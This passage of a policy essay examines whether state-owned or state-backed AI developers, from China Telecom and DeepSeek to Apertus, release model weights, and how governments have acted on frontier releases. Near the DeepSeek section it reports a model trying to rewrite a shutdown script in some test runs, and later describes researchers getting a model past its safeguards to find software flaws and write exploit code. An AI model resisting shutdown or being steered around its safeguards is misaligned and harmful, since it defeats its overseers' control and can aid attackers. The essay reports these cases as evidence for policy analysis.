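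Cyclades and Transpac both cut data into small packets. Cyclades forwarded each packet separately without guaranteeing delivery, and the computers at each end put the packets in order and requested any that were missing. Transpac first set up a connection between the two computers, much like a telephone call, and the network delivered the packets in order. This gave customers a reliable service with little work on their side. It also let the operator keep control of the important functions and the means of charging for them.

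The government backed Transpac, which opened in 1978. Cyclades lost its funding and closed in 1981. But Pouzin's team had published its work, and the American designers of the internet adopted the idea of leaving reliability to the computers at the ends of the network.

Transpac used X.25, a published international standard that telephone administrations had helped to write, and it served French businesses well for years. Although the standard was public, the operator kept control of the network. An AI developer does something similar when it publishes a detailed paper about a model but offers only hosted access to the model itself.

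### The hidden page and turbo codes

In the 1970s the British Post Office, which ran the country's telephones, developed a service that displayed pages of information on a television set. One of its engineers, Desmond Sargent, thought of storing each page in two parts. One part appeared on the screen, and the other was hidden and held the addresses of related pages, so that a user could call one up by pressing a key. The Post Office began applying for patents in 1976, and the United States granted one in 1989.

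By 2000 the patent belonged to BT, a fully private company that had taken over the telephone service. BT claimed that the patent covered links on the Web, asked American internet providers for fees and sued one of them, Prodigy. It lost in 2002, partly because the patent described terminals connected to one central computer, which the internet does not have.

A public body had made the invention, but a private company later tried to charge for its use on the Web. CERN had prevented this for its own Web software by giving up its rights to it in 1993. If a state keeps the rights to its technology, or keeps a model's weights to itself, the next owner can decide whether to restrict access or charge for it.

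While still state-owned, France Télécom earned money from a more successful patent, which covered turbo codes. These codes correct errors in radio signals and come close to the theoretical limit on how much data a noisy channel can carry. Claude Berrou invented them at a public engineering school in Brittany with France Télécom's support, and he and two colleagues presented them in 1993. France Télécom licensed the patents to manufacturers, and both 3G and 4G phones use the codes. The main patents expired in 2013. Like Fraunhofer with the MP3, France Télécom let everyone read the method and charged those who used it. Some later standards adopted a rival method that did not require these licences and also had technical advantages.

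### China Telecom's models

China Telecom, which the Chinese state controls, has published more of its own AI models than most operators. *TeleChat Technical Report* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the first series, which has models with 3, 7 and 12 billion parameters. The company released the chat versions of the two larger models, along with code and about a terabyte of training text. According to the report, the developers of leading models such as GPT-4 disclose few details, which makes those models hard for outsiders to examine or adapt. The download page for the largest TeleChat model (Tele-AI, *TeleChat-12B*) lists the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use.

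The 3-billion-parameter model was the smallest of the three, so danger is unlikely to explain why it was missing from this release. He and his colleagues did, however, filter the training text for violent and 'politically sensitive' material, and set the filter to remove too much rather than too little. Such filtering can let a state publish a model's weights while limiting the political information the model contains. Private Chinese developers also have to follow the state's content rules, so this precaution may have little to do with ownership.

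The next releases were much larger. In 2024 China Telecom announced TeleChat2-115B, an open model with 115 billion parameters. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (Wang, Liu et al., 2025) lists six models with public weights, three with 35 billion parameters and three with 115 billion. It reports that the best one, T1-115B, beat OpenAI's o1-mini and GPT-4o, which were both at least ten months old by then. China Telecom was therefore publishing its strongest named models, but they were behind the frontier.

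Its releases had also become less complete in some respects. The European Open Source AI Index's *TeleChat* entry records that TeleChat2.5 has public weights but no base model (the version before chat training), no documented training data and no known licence. Without a licence, a company cannot be sure it is allowed to build a product on the model.

TeleChat3 followed around the end of 2025. MindSpore (2026), the website of the Huawei software that China Telecom uses for training, lists two open models in the series, with 105 and 36 billion parameters. China Telecom has since renamed its models Xing. It published a 29-billion-parameter model in September 2026 and the 285-billion-parameter Xing4.1-Preview in November. The company offered the latter's weights and hosted access together, according to 量子位's *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site.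 IT之家's *中国电信发布星辰大模型 Xing4.1-Preview，基于国产芯片、框架完成训练* (2026) reports that the weights were already on the main download sites by the formal launch on 4 December.

Xing4.1-Preview is a competitive model. 量子位 reports that it came third for coding and joint third for agent tasks in the November rankings of SuperCLUE, a Chinese testing project. In coding, it scored 10 points more than the fourth-placed model, a version of DeepSeek V4.

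### The trillion-parameter models

China Telecom has also trained larger models but does not seem to have published the finished ones. South China Morning Post's *China Telecom say AI model with 1 trillion parameters trained with Chinese chips* reports that the 2024 announcement covered TeleChat2-115B and a larger, unnamed model. The company called only TeleChat2-115B open-source. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes three TeleChat3 models with 105, 438 and 1,119 billion parameters and mentions 'open-sourcing the models' without saying which. MindSpore mentions no weights for the two largest, and RCR Wireless News' *China Telecom built its own AI models with home-grown hardware* calls the 105-billion-parameter model the flagship.

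| Date | Largest finished model with public weights | Larger models in China Telecom's own series |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 12 billion parameters | None reported |
| September 2024 | 115 billion | One with 1 trillion |
| January 2026 | 115 billion | 438 billion and 1,119 billion |
| November 2026 | 285 billion | The two above, and a new trillion-parameter model in training |

The one partial exception is Tele-FLM-1T, a trillion-parameter model that China Telecom's AI institute and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed research body, published in 2024. They had trained it only briefly at that size and offered it as a starting point for further research rather than a finished product.

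A model with more parameters is not always better, so China Telecom may not be keeping its best models for itself, though that is the obvious explanation for which ones it releases. The engineers told 量子位 that their new trillion-parameter model at one stage did worse on tests than the 285-billion-parameter one, even though it predicted its training text more accurately. They traced the fault to small numerical differences between training and use, and fixed it. If the earlier very large models had similar problems, the company may have had nothing worth publishing. Liu and colleagues write mainly about how to train at that scale, which would fit a model built partly to test the equipment.

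Security is a less likely reason. China Telecom has not cited any danger from these models, and Moonshot, a private Chinese company, has openly released Kimi K3, which has almost ten times as many parameters as Xing4.1-Preview. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) celebrated Kimi K3 as the largest open model in the world, which a city government is unlikely to have done if it wanted large models kept secret. On this comparison, the state operator has been no more open than its private rival overall, and less open with large models.

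*TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), the company's latest technical report, describes trillion-parameter training as 'ongoing' and includes no promise to publish the result. Whether the company publishes that model will be a better test of its openness than its record so far.

### Other operators

China Mobile, another state-controlled operator, mostly offers models made by other developers. In 2025 its Jiutian platform reportedly hosted 274 open-source models and 10 proprietary ones, counting those from other developers. China Mobile has published some models of its own, including a mathematics model with 8 billion parameters, but the platform depends heavily on other developers' willingness to publish. China Mobile and China Telecom also have an interest in open models because they are investors in DeepSeek.

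NTT, in which the Japanese government owns about a third of the shares, has sold its tsuzumi language model since March 2024 without making the weights public. The first commercial version had 7 billion parameters, and tsuzumi 2, released in October 2025, has 30 billion. NTT designed both to run on a single graphics chip, so that a hospital or a bank can keep the model and its own data on its premises. This gives customers more control than hosted access would, but only under a contract with NTT. Because models of this size are well below the frontier, commercial reasons explain the restriction much better than security does.

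The Swiss state owns 51% of Swisscom, which has concentrated on hosting and supports Apertus, an open model built by Swiss public universities. Private operators also publish weights. In 2025, South Korea's SK Telecom and KT both released language models for anyone to download. SK Telecom's had 72 billion parameters, more than twice as many as tsuzumi 2.

The size of the state's stake does not predict these policies well. The operators with a state majority lean towards open models, but so do two Korean operators that no state controls. NTT sells a small model rather than publishing it, although publishing it would carry little risk. There are too few cases to separate the effect of ownership from that of each country's AI policy.

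### Why free weights can pay

A network operator can profit from a model it gives away, because it sells the computing power and network connections that people need to use the model. The weights of Xing4.1-Preview would fill the memory of four H100 chips, compared with 35 for Kimi K3, but many companies that want to use Xing4.1-Preview will still rent a server instead of buying one.

The French telephone administration used the same approach in the 1980s with Minitel, a small screen and keyboard for reading online services. It gave the basic terminals to telephone subscribers for free and charged for the time they spent connected. Other companies supplied most of the services, and the administration collected the charges, kept a share and passed on the rest to them.

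Whether an operator earns more by releasing a model depends on what it could have charged for the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operator keeps its weights private and has 1,000 customers. Each pays $20 a month for the model and brings in another $30 of profit on computing, for a total of $50,000 a month. If the operator publishes the weights, 8,000 people use the model, but nobody pays the $20 and some users run the model elsewhere. The operator still earns more if at least 1,667 of the 8,000, or about 21%, rent its computers at the same $30 profit.

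If the model is good enough that customers would pay $200 a month for it, keeping the weights private brings in $230,000. After a release, almost 96% of the 8,000 users would have to rent the operator's computers to make up for the lost revenue. That is very unlikely, because competitors can host the same weights. Releasing the weights therefore makes more sense for a company with a large cloud business and a model that is good but not exceptional.

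China Telecom's conduct fits this account. Wang and colleagues trained their models in a Shanghai data centre owned by the company's cloud business. They describe how models of different sizes could share work between a customer's device, a nearby computer and the cloud, which would send more traffic over the network. The company also keeps adding capacity, and Global Times' *Can China’s chips power its AI boom?* (2026) reports a recent tender for about 5,248 AI servers. Operators also build AI into larger contracts. *Operator Best Practices AI Large Model Empowering Verticals Use Cases* (2025), a collection from the mobile operators' trade association GSMA, groups such projects under headings including manufacturing, healthcare and public services.

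This doesn't prove that cloud sales are the motive, and China Telecom gives other reasons. DoNews' *星辰大模型Xing4.1-Preview正式发布 以技术创新推动国产AI普惠应用* reports that the company wants to make AI cheaper and easier for companies and developers to adopt. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and since 2024 China Telecom has also stressed that it trains its models on Chinese chips. The institute said that its 2024 models showed 'total self-sufficiency' in training. *TeleChat to Xing4* explains in detail how to train on Huawei's chips, which should help other Chinese companies do the same. A private cloud company would gain much less from teaching its competitors. This is the clearest sign in the operators' record of a public owner pursuing a national aim, although it also benefits Huawei, a private company whose engineers helped write the TeleChat3 report.

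### From an operator to a frontier laboratory

A frontier laboratory earns most of its money from the model itself, so the argument for free weights applies to it only weakly. OpenAI and Anthropic also rent much of their computing from other companies. If either published its best model, much of the resulting spending on servers would go to Microsoft, Amazon or Google. State ownership could change this if the state also owned a large cloud business and judged the two together. The Chinese government is in that position with its telecom operators, but the US government would not be, even with a 5% stake in OpenAI.

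The operators' AI models also provide almost no evidence about whether state-owned firms would restrict models for security reasons. None of these firms is known to have had a finished model clearly ahead of the best open ones, so none has had to choose between publishing a dangerous capability and withholding it. The old rules on telephone equipment suggest that an operator with something to protect will readily cite safety, but those rules concern a monopoly, and AI developers have strong competitors.

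China Telecom could face that choice if its next trillion-parameter model is strong enough. Even then, ownership might not explain its decision, because Chinese ministries can instruct private developers too.

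## What AI developers owned or funded by states release today

Most of the AI developers that states own or pay for are universities and research institutes rather than telecom firms. Nearly all of them publish model weights, and a few also publish their training data and code, which companies rarely do. This is limited evidence that public ownership leads to open release, because none of these developers has a general-purpose model at the frontier, and companies that trail the frontier often publish their models too.

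### Eleven state-backed developers

The table lists one large release, not always the newest, from each of eleven developers or national programmes. All the models have public weights.

| Developer | Who owns or pays | Model, parameters and year | Also public | Licence | Main aim | Level at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss public universities | Apertus 1.5, 70 billion (2026) | Data recipe, code | Permissive | Lawful data, many languages | Well behind |
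| Falcon | Abu Dhabi government | Falcon 180B, 180 billion (2023) | Part of the data | Own licence, limits hosting | Wider access to AI | Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
| K2 | Abu Dhabi's state-funded AI university | K2-V2, 70 billion (2025) | Data, code | Apache 2.0 | Reproducible research | Behind the best open models |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Chinese state bodies | Intern-S1-Pro, 1 trillion (2026) | Some code | Apache 2.0 | Scientific research | Strong in some sciences, behind overall |
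| Beijing Academy of AI | Chinese state bodies | Emu3.5, 34 billion (2025) | Some code | Apache 2.0 | Research on images and text | Near Google's image model |
| GigaChat | Sber, a Russian state-controlled bank | GigaChat 3 Ultra, 702 billion (2025) | Little | MIT | Russian-language AI | Behind the best open models |
| ALIA | Spanish government | ALIA-40B, 40 billion (2025) | Code, some data | Apache 2.0 | Spain's languages | Well behind |
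| SEA-LION | Singapore government | SEA-LION v3.5, 70 billion (2025) | Some data | Follows the original model's | South-East Asian languages | Similar to the original model |
| LLM-jp | Japan's National Institute of Informatics | LLM-jp-3, 172 billion (2024) | Data, code | Own licence | Open research in Japanese | About GPT-3.5 in Japanese |
| OpenEuroLLM | EU grant and partners | Test models, 2 billion (2025) | Data, code | Apache 2.0 | European languages | For research only |
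| South Korea's national programme | Private firms with state support | SK Telecom's A.X K1, 519 billion (2026) | Little | Apache 2.0 | Domestic models near the frontier | Behind |

The MIT licence, like Apache 2.0, permits commercial use. The most open developers in the table are research bodies with no product to sell. Sber and SK Telecom, which have paying customers, published much larger models but little of what went into them.

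Some of these public developers also rely on companies that publish weights. Singapore's researchers adapted models from Meta, Google and Alibaba instead of training their large models from scratch. The Shanghai laboratory built Intern-S1, the predecessor of the model in the table, on Alibaba's Qwen3. If those companies stopped publishing weights, the public laboratories would have to pay for much more training or keep using older models.

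Many of the projects have the stated goal of 'sovereign AI', meaning that a country can run AI without depending on a foreign supplier. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026), an opinion paper, argues that open-weight models give governments this control because no vendor can withdraw them. This explains why a government would want weights, and sovereignty is a good reason for a state to pay for a model. But it is a weak reason to publish the model, because a government that owns a laboratory already has the weights and could share them with its own ministries, hospitals and companies while keeping them from everyone else.

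### Models that state owners sold or restricted

Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, which makes Falcon, at first tried to earn money from its weights. In May 2023 it published a 40-billion-parameter model and asked businesses for a 10% royalty once they earned more than $1 million from it. It dropped the royalty within days. The licence for Falcon 180B, released that September, allowed most uses for free, but companies needed separate permission to sell hosted access to the model. This clause could not have been a security measure, because anyone could already download the weights.

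For most of 2025, Sber sold hosted access to its best GigaChat models and had published none larger than 20 billion parameters. In November it published its 702-billion-parameter model. By then DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot had published strong models that Russian companies could use for free, so Sber probably had less to lose by publishing its own. China Telecom has published its mid-sized TeleChat models but apparently not its largest finished ones, and it may also be weighing what it would lose by publishing them.

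These restrictions seem commercially motivated. The developers in the table had little security reason to withhold a general-purpose model, because stronger ones were usually already available to download.

### Apertus

Two Swiss public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released the Apertus models with the national supercomputing centre in September 2025. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes two models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens of text from 1,811 languages. About 40% of the text was not in English.

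Hernández-Cano and his colleagues published the model's weights along with the training code, the tests, copies of the model from different stages of training, and scripts that rebuild the training data from public sources. With these, other researchers can check what the model was trained on, see when it acquired an ability, or repeat part of the work with one thing changed, which they couldn't do with the weights alone.

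The team could disclose its data partly because it had been careful about what it used. Many websites have a file called robots.txt that lists what automated programs may not copy. The team followed the January 2025 versions of these files and applied them to older copies of the sites as well, removing text that the owners had since withdrawn. It also trained the model with a method called the Goldfish objective to keep it from reproducing its sources. A language model normally learns to predict every token in a text. Under this method it skips some of them, so it never learns a whole passage word for word. The team reports that this worked even for passages that appeared 128 times in the training data.

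A company that has trained on copyrighted books has a legal reason to keep its data secret, whoever owns it. If a government bought such a company, publishing the training data could expose the government to the same copyright lawsuits the company would face. Apertus shows that a public laboratory can be this open when it plans for openness from the start, but it doesn't show that a closed laboratory would become open after a change of owner.

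This openness has not made Apertus a strong competitor. Ibrahim's *has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (2026) reports that people downloaded it more than four million times in its first year, but that weaknesses on key tasks still limit it. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Open weights, open data, open science* says the current version, Apertus 1.5, reasons better and can process more than text. It comes in the same two sizes as before, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 40 times as many parameters as the larger one.

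Open release also left the Swiss researchers with little information about how people used their model. In September 2026 the Swiss company Proton added Apertus 1.5 to its AI assistant. *Apertus partners with Proton’s Lumo AI assistant* (Anchisi, 2026) says this gave the team its first direct feedback from real-world use. Developers that sell hosted access can get such feedback every day, so a state laboratory that wanted to catch up with the frontier would have a reason to offer a hosted service as well as release its weights.

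Releasing Apertus was an easy choice for the Swiss team, because the team gave up little revenue and much more capable models were already free to download.

### Grants that require open release

States can also obtain open models by paying for them. In the European Union's Large AI Grand Challenge, four young companies won a total of €1 million and 8 million hours of computing time in 2024. In return, each had to either release its model under an open-source licence for non-commercial use or publish its research findings, so a winner could have published a paper and withheld its weights. One winner, the Latvian company Tilde, published a 30-billion-parameter model the following year.

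OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of about 20 universities, companies and computing centres, promises to make its models, software and data fully open. It has a budget of around €37 million, more than half of it from the EU. Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, only asks researchers to make their data 'as open as possible, as closed as necessary', which lets them withhold results for commercial or security reasons.

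In 2025, South Korea chose five teams to build models with at least 95% of the performance of leading foreign ones, and supported them with computing power, data or help with hiring. It expected the teams to open their models so that other Korean companies could build on them. SK Telecom's A.X K1 came out of this programme. In the United States, the National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia committed a combined $152 million in 2025 to a project led by the Allen Institute for AI, a private non-profit, to build fully open models for science.

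In these programmes the state is a customer or funder, and the terms of the deal require openness, as they would under Hedlin's proposal. Such terms suit models that will probably be less capable than the leading ones. A government that expected its grant to produce the world's most capable model might well ask for an exception on security grounds.

### Who owns DeepSeek

DeepSeek is a private developer that was already publishing its weights when the state invested in it. The hedge fund manager Liang Wenfeng founded the company in 2023 and took no outside money for three years. *DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (Lazarus, 2026) reported in May 2026 that its first outside investment had come from the Chinese government. The state's part turned out to be small. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026)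 says that Liang led the first round himself with about 20 billion yuan, although people had expected a state chip fund to lead it.

| | First round (June 2026) | Second round (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | About 51 billion yuan | 105.5 billion yuan |
| Share from state investors | About 2% | About 27% |
| State investors | National AI fund | China Mobile, China Telecom, CICC, CITIC Securities, China Life |
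| State investors with votes | National AI fund | None |

The amounts in the table come from *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026). The state's shares come from *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (杨, 2026), which summarises The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*.

Liang kept control of DeepSeek by having most first-round investors put their capital into a partnership he manages, give up voting rights and agree not to sell for five years. Only the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund invested directly, kept its votes and was free to sell at any time, according to EMSNow's *DeepSeek Completes First Funding Round, Raises Over CNY 50 Billion*. These details come from unnamed sources, and The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure* notes that Reuters could not immediately verify them. But Bloomberg's sources also said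 that the fund had received votes while Tencent and JD had not, according to Techmeme's *Sources*.

The fund's votes probably give it little influence. It paid about 0.98 billion yuan when the company was worth around 400 billion, which would buy about 0.25% of the shares. The second round would have diluted this to about 0.2%. Ordinary shares of that size cannot block decisions, though special rights could give them more influence. In 2021, for example, a Chinese state entity bought 1% of a key subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, and received one of the subsidiary's three board seats.

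The second round brought in much more state money but gave the state no additional votes. Its investors hold their shares through a partnership that owns 17.3% of DeepSeek, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (2026) reports that the partnership's managing partner did not change when the 31 new investors joined, and 郑 adds that Liang owns 99% of the managing partner. China Mobile supplied about 7.7% of the round's money, so it indirectly owns about 1.3% of DeepSeek.

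If state investors supplied 27% of the second round, they own about 4.7% of DeepSeek through the partnership. The national fund's shares bring the total to about 4.9%, close to the 5% stake that OpenAI reportedly offered the US government, so DeepSeek is a useful precedent for that plan.

### DeepSeek's releases since the investment

DeepSeek kept publishing weights after the state invested. A release notice that also lists the company's later announcements shows four model releases between August and October 2026 (DeepSeek, 2025). *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, a survey of new open models, includes the most recent of the four, V4.1-Flash-1017 (Brand and Lambert, 2026).

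*DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that Liang pledged in at least one meeting with investors to keep developing open-source models, and that managers said research would come before short-term sales. The open-source policy therefore came from the founder, and the investors knew about it when they bought shares. An owner more interested in revenue might have asked for a different policy.

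On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published new conditions for releasing weights. It still intends to publish its models, but hosted access and open weights now need separate approvals. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) explains that the company will assess each model for risks of cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each risk, it will compare the model with other developers' models and place it in one of three tiers.

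| Tier | Ability in the risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | The usual safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open model, below leading closed models | Analysis against 'red lines', mitigation, tests without safeguards, approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above leading closed models | Recorded evidence of a safety margin below the red lines, and the committee's approval |

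Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 in the British and American exploit-building test but fell well short of the best closed models. It would probably have been in tier L2 for cyberattacks if it had been DeepSeek's model. Apertus would probably be in L1 for everything. A developer that has the strongest open models would usually start in L2 or above, because each new model would be at least as strong as the best open model already available.

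DeepSeek also plans to record both the marginal risk of each release and how much it adds to total risk over time, which could reveal risk building up across many small steps. But *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) points out that the company will rely on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits, and does not promise to publish its full safety analysis for the strongest models. If DeepSeek withholds a model, outsiders may be unable to tell whether the model failed the test or the company preferred to sell access to it.

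The state's investment probably does not explain the conditions, although they came less than two months after the second funding round. State shareholders have almost no votes, and the ethics committee's members come from DeepSeek's own departments, according to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026). Private American developers were becoming more cautious at the same time. 刘 notes that OpenAI had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards and that Anthropic had postponed training its next model from November to January.

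DeepSeek also had new evidence about its own model from tests it had commissioned from the safety organisation Concordia AI. V4-Pro tried to rewrite a script meant to shut it down, doing so in 40% of runs without the hosted service's safeguards and 12% with them. The higher figure is the relevant one for downloaded weights, which run without those safeguards. The state may have had some influence through research rather than ownership, since the new policy refers to red lines from a framework that Concordia AI wrote with the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory.

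TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) appeared a day after the policy, and nobody yet knows whether the policy will stop a release. Commercial pressure may also grow, because 郑 reports that DeepSeek has hired CITIC Securities to prepare a stock market listing, after which investors may care more about profit than Liang does.

### Why laboratories behind the frontier publish

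DeepSeek's tiers are a written version of a rule that many developers seem to follow informally: the further a model trails the leading ones, the easier it is to publish. A trailing laboratory that publishes gives up little revenue and adds little danger, and it can gain reputation, outside help and users.

Private challengers have the same reasons to release open weights. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes how Chinese developers rushed to build their own models after ChatGPT appeared, many at first using Meta's open-weight Llama. They were latecomers with few foreign customers, and open weights soon became central to their work. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) notes that observers had predicted since January 2025 that Beijing would force its developers to close their models, but the open releases continued. The Chinese commerce ministry's October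 draft on technology exports could still change this.

State laboratories mostly publish their model weights, but all of them trail the frontier. Private laboratories that trail it often publish theirs too, while the private leaders don't release their best weights. Separating the effect of ownership from the effect of being behind would require a state laboratory in the lead, and there isn't one in general-purpose AI.

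How much we can learn from a state laboratory's releases depends on whether it is leading or trailing, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a leading state laboratory has a 60% chance of publishing its best model under one theory and a 10% chance under a rival theory, while a trailing one has a 90% chance under both. Publication by ten trailing laboratories would then not be evidence for either theory over the other. But if someone thought the theories equally likely and then saw one leading state laboratory publish, the first theory's probability would rise from 50% to 86%. If the laboratory withheld its model, that probability would fall to 31%.

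### State and private developers of similar ability

The next best evidence comes from comparing public and private developers whose models are about equally strong. Among the most open developers, purpose seems to matter more than ownership. Hernández-Cano and colleagues name a few earlier developers that published more than weights, including the Allen Institute for AI and EleutherAI. Both are private non-profit organisations, and the Allen Institute publishes its data, code and intermediate models much as the Swiss team behind Apertus does. Like the Swiss team, both exist to do research and have no shareholders.

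Among companies and larger laboratories, the comparisons point in different directions.

- In Russia, the state-controlled Sber was the more open. In 2025 it published a model with 702 billion parameters, while the private company Yandex published one with 8 billion and sold access to its stronger models.
- In China, there was little difference at the trillion-parameter scale. Moonshot published Kimi K2 in July 2025, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published Intern-S1-Pro about seven months later.
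- In 2023, Abu Dhabi's Falcon 180B and Meta's Llama 2 both had public weights and commercial limits. Falcon's licence restricted companies that wanted to host the model, while Meta's required the very largest technology companies to ask permission.
- In Japan, a public institute published LLM-jp with its data, while NTT, which is partly state-owned, sold its much smaller tsuzumi model.

The Russian case fits the view that state ownership promotes openness, but Sber is a bank that can earn money from its customers in other ways, whereas cloud services matter more to Yandex. The Japanese case suggests that the type of organisation matters, since the state has a role in both developers. None of these pairs is closely matched, because the developers differ in size, customers and goals as well as ownership.

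Purely private developers are also hard to find in China. Chen (2026) reports in *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* that state-affiliated investors supplied over 90% of the capital committed in 2025 to the Chinese private-equity funds and deals that one data provider tracked, up from just under 79% in 2021. Chen counts Zhipu, now called Z.ai, among the firms with state money. Z.ai published the weights of its GLM models for the same competitive reasons as its rivals, so a passive state investor should get little of the credit. If a small state holding were enough to make a developer public, those models would count as state releases and the state would look much more open.

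On this evidence, state-backed developers are at least as willing to publish weights as similarly capable private ones, and public research bodies are unusually willing to publish their data. The difference in data is easier to attribute to public funding, because companies seldom publish their data even when they publish weights.

### State developers that lead in one field

Weather forecasting is a narrow test of what a public developer does when it leads its field. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which 23 member states fund and govern, makes some of the world's best forecasts. In February 2025 it began using its own AI model, AIFS, for daily forecasting and published the weights under a licence that allows commercial use. Google DeepMind had published the weights of its GraphCast weather model in 2023, but at first only for non-commercial use.

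The centre, a public developer at the frontier, was more open than a private developer of similar ability. This is better evidence for the effect of ownership than a dozen language models that trail the frontier. But the centre had little reason to fear misuse, and its members already paid for most of its work. Even with a scientific mission, it was slow to give up revenue. It sold much of its forecast data for many years and finished opening its real-time data only in October 2025.

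Emu3.5, the Beijing Academy's image model, is a weaker example of the same kind. The academy published the weights and reported that the model edited pictures about as well as Google's closed image model of the time. Neither case involves an ability as dangerous as finding software flaws, and neither laboratory had an income like OpenAI's to lose.

### What a leading state laboratory would add

If a state-owned laboratory built the world's strongest general model and published the weights, it would do something no leading private developer does now. One such release would be strong evidence that public ownership can cause openness. Withholding the weights would be weaker evidence about the effect of public ownership, because the leading companies already withhold theirs.

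If a laboratory refused to release a model's weights, its reasons would be clearer if we knew whether it also turned away paying customers. Its treatment of older models would be even better evidence. Once open models had caught up with an older model, a laboratory worried mainly about danger could publish the old weights, as DeepSeek's tiers would allow, while one protecting its sales might keep them private for years.

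The best comparison for a state-owned laboratory would be a private one of the same strength in the same country, under the same rules. If the government took over one leading American company and its rivals stayed private, researchers could compare the company's releases before and after the takeover and check whether its rivals' releases changed too. DeepSeek could reach the frontier sooner than any wholly state-owned laboratory, but as long as Liang controls the votes, its decision to publish or withhold would mostly be evidence of his preferences rather than of the effect of state ownership.

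## What governments have done when they could block a release

No state owns the world's strongest general-purpose model, but the American and Chinese governments have both had to decide whether private companies could release models at or near the frontier. These decisions are the closest evidence of what a state wants when a model is valuable and possibly dangerous. But both governments acted as regulators, so others bore most of the losses from a restriction.

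### American policy before 2026

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, advised against restricting open-weight models for the time being. It thought there was too little evidence to show either that restrictions were necessary or that they never would be. It recommended that the government gather and assess evidence about the risks and be ready to act.

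The Biden administration was stricter about closed models than open ones. In January 2025, in its last days, it issued a rule that would have controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models for the first time, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). The rule exempted open-weight models, as the law firm Thompson Hine explains. A developer might therefore have needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer but not to publish them openly.

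The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before its main requirements took effect. Two months later, its AI Action Plan supported open weights. According to Washington Examiner's *Trump rolls out ‘Winning the AI Race’ action plan*, the government intended to encourage them by giving start-ups and researchers better access to computing power. The two administrations disagreed about how to control closed models, but neither had restricted open ones. At that point, neither had faced a model as good at hacking as those of 2026.

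### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic restricted its strongest hacking model before the government ordered it to. In April 2026, The Information reports, the company shared Mythos with selected partners instead of offering it to the public. On 9 June it released a newer model in two versions. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of partners for defensive security work, and Fable 5, with much stronger safeguards, went on general sale.

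Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national used either version. The order applied to foreigners living in the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that the department's letter gave no details of the security concern. It added that the government should have the power to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

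The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the open-weight developer Moonshot, could write the same demonstration. If Anthropic is right, Fable 5 added almost no risk, and the order took a monitored service away from foreigners who could get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in reaching that conclusion.

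The Commerce Department's order was legally untested. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to give it power over remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but Anthropic had already complied, so doubts about the law did not stop the government from acting quickly.

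The restrictions lasted less than three weeks. On 26 June the department let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5, including over 100 companies and federal agencies according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The department lifted the controls on both versions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless programming work more often.

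In return, the government gained influence over later releases, probably more than a shareholder with 5% of the votes could have expected. DW describes a letter, seen by Reuters, that lists Anthropic's promises, including one to look for security risks and deal with them. Cyber Security News (2026) adds that Anthropic agreed to work with officials on how it releases current and future models. The company also offered the government early access to its most capable models, staff to help with testing, and computing power for research.

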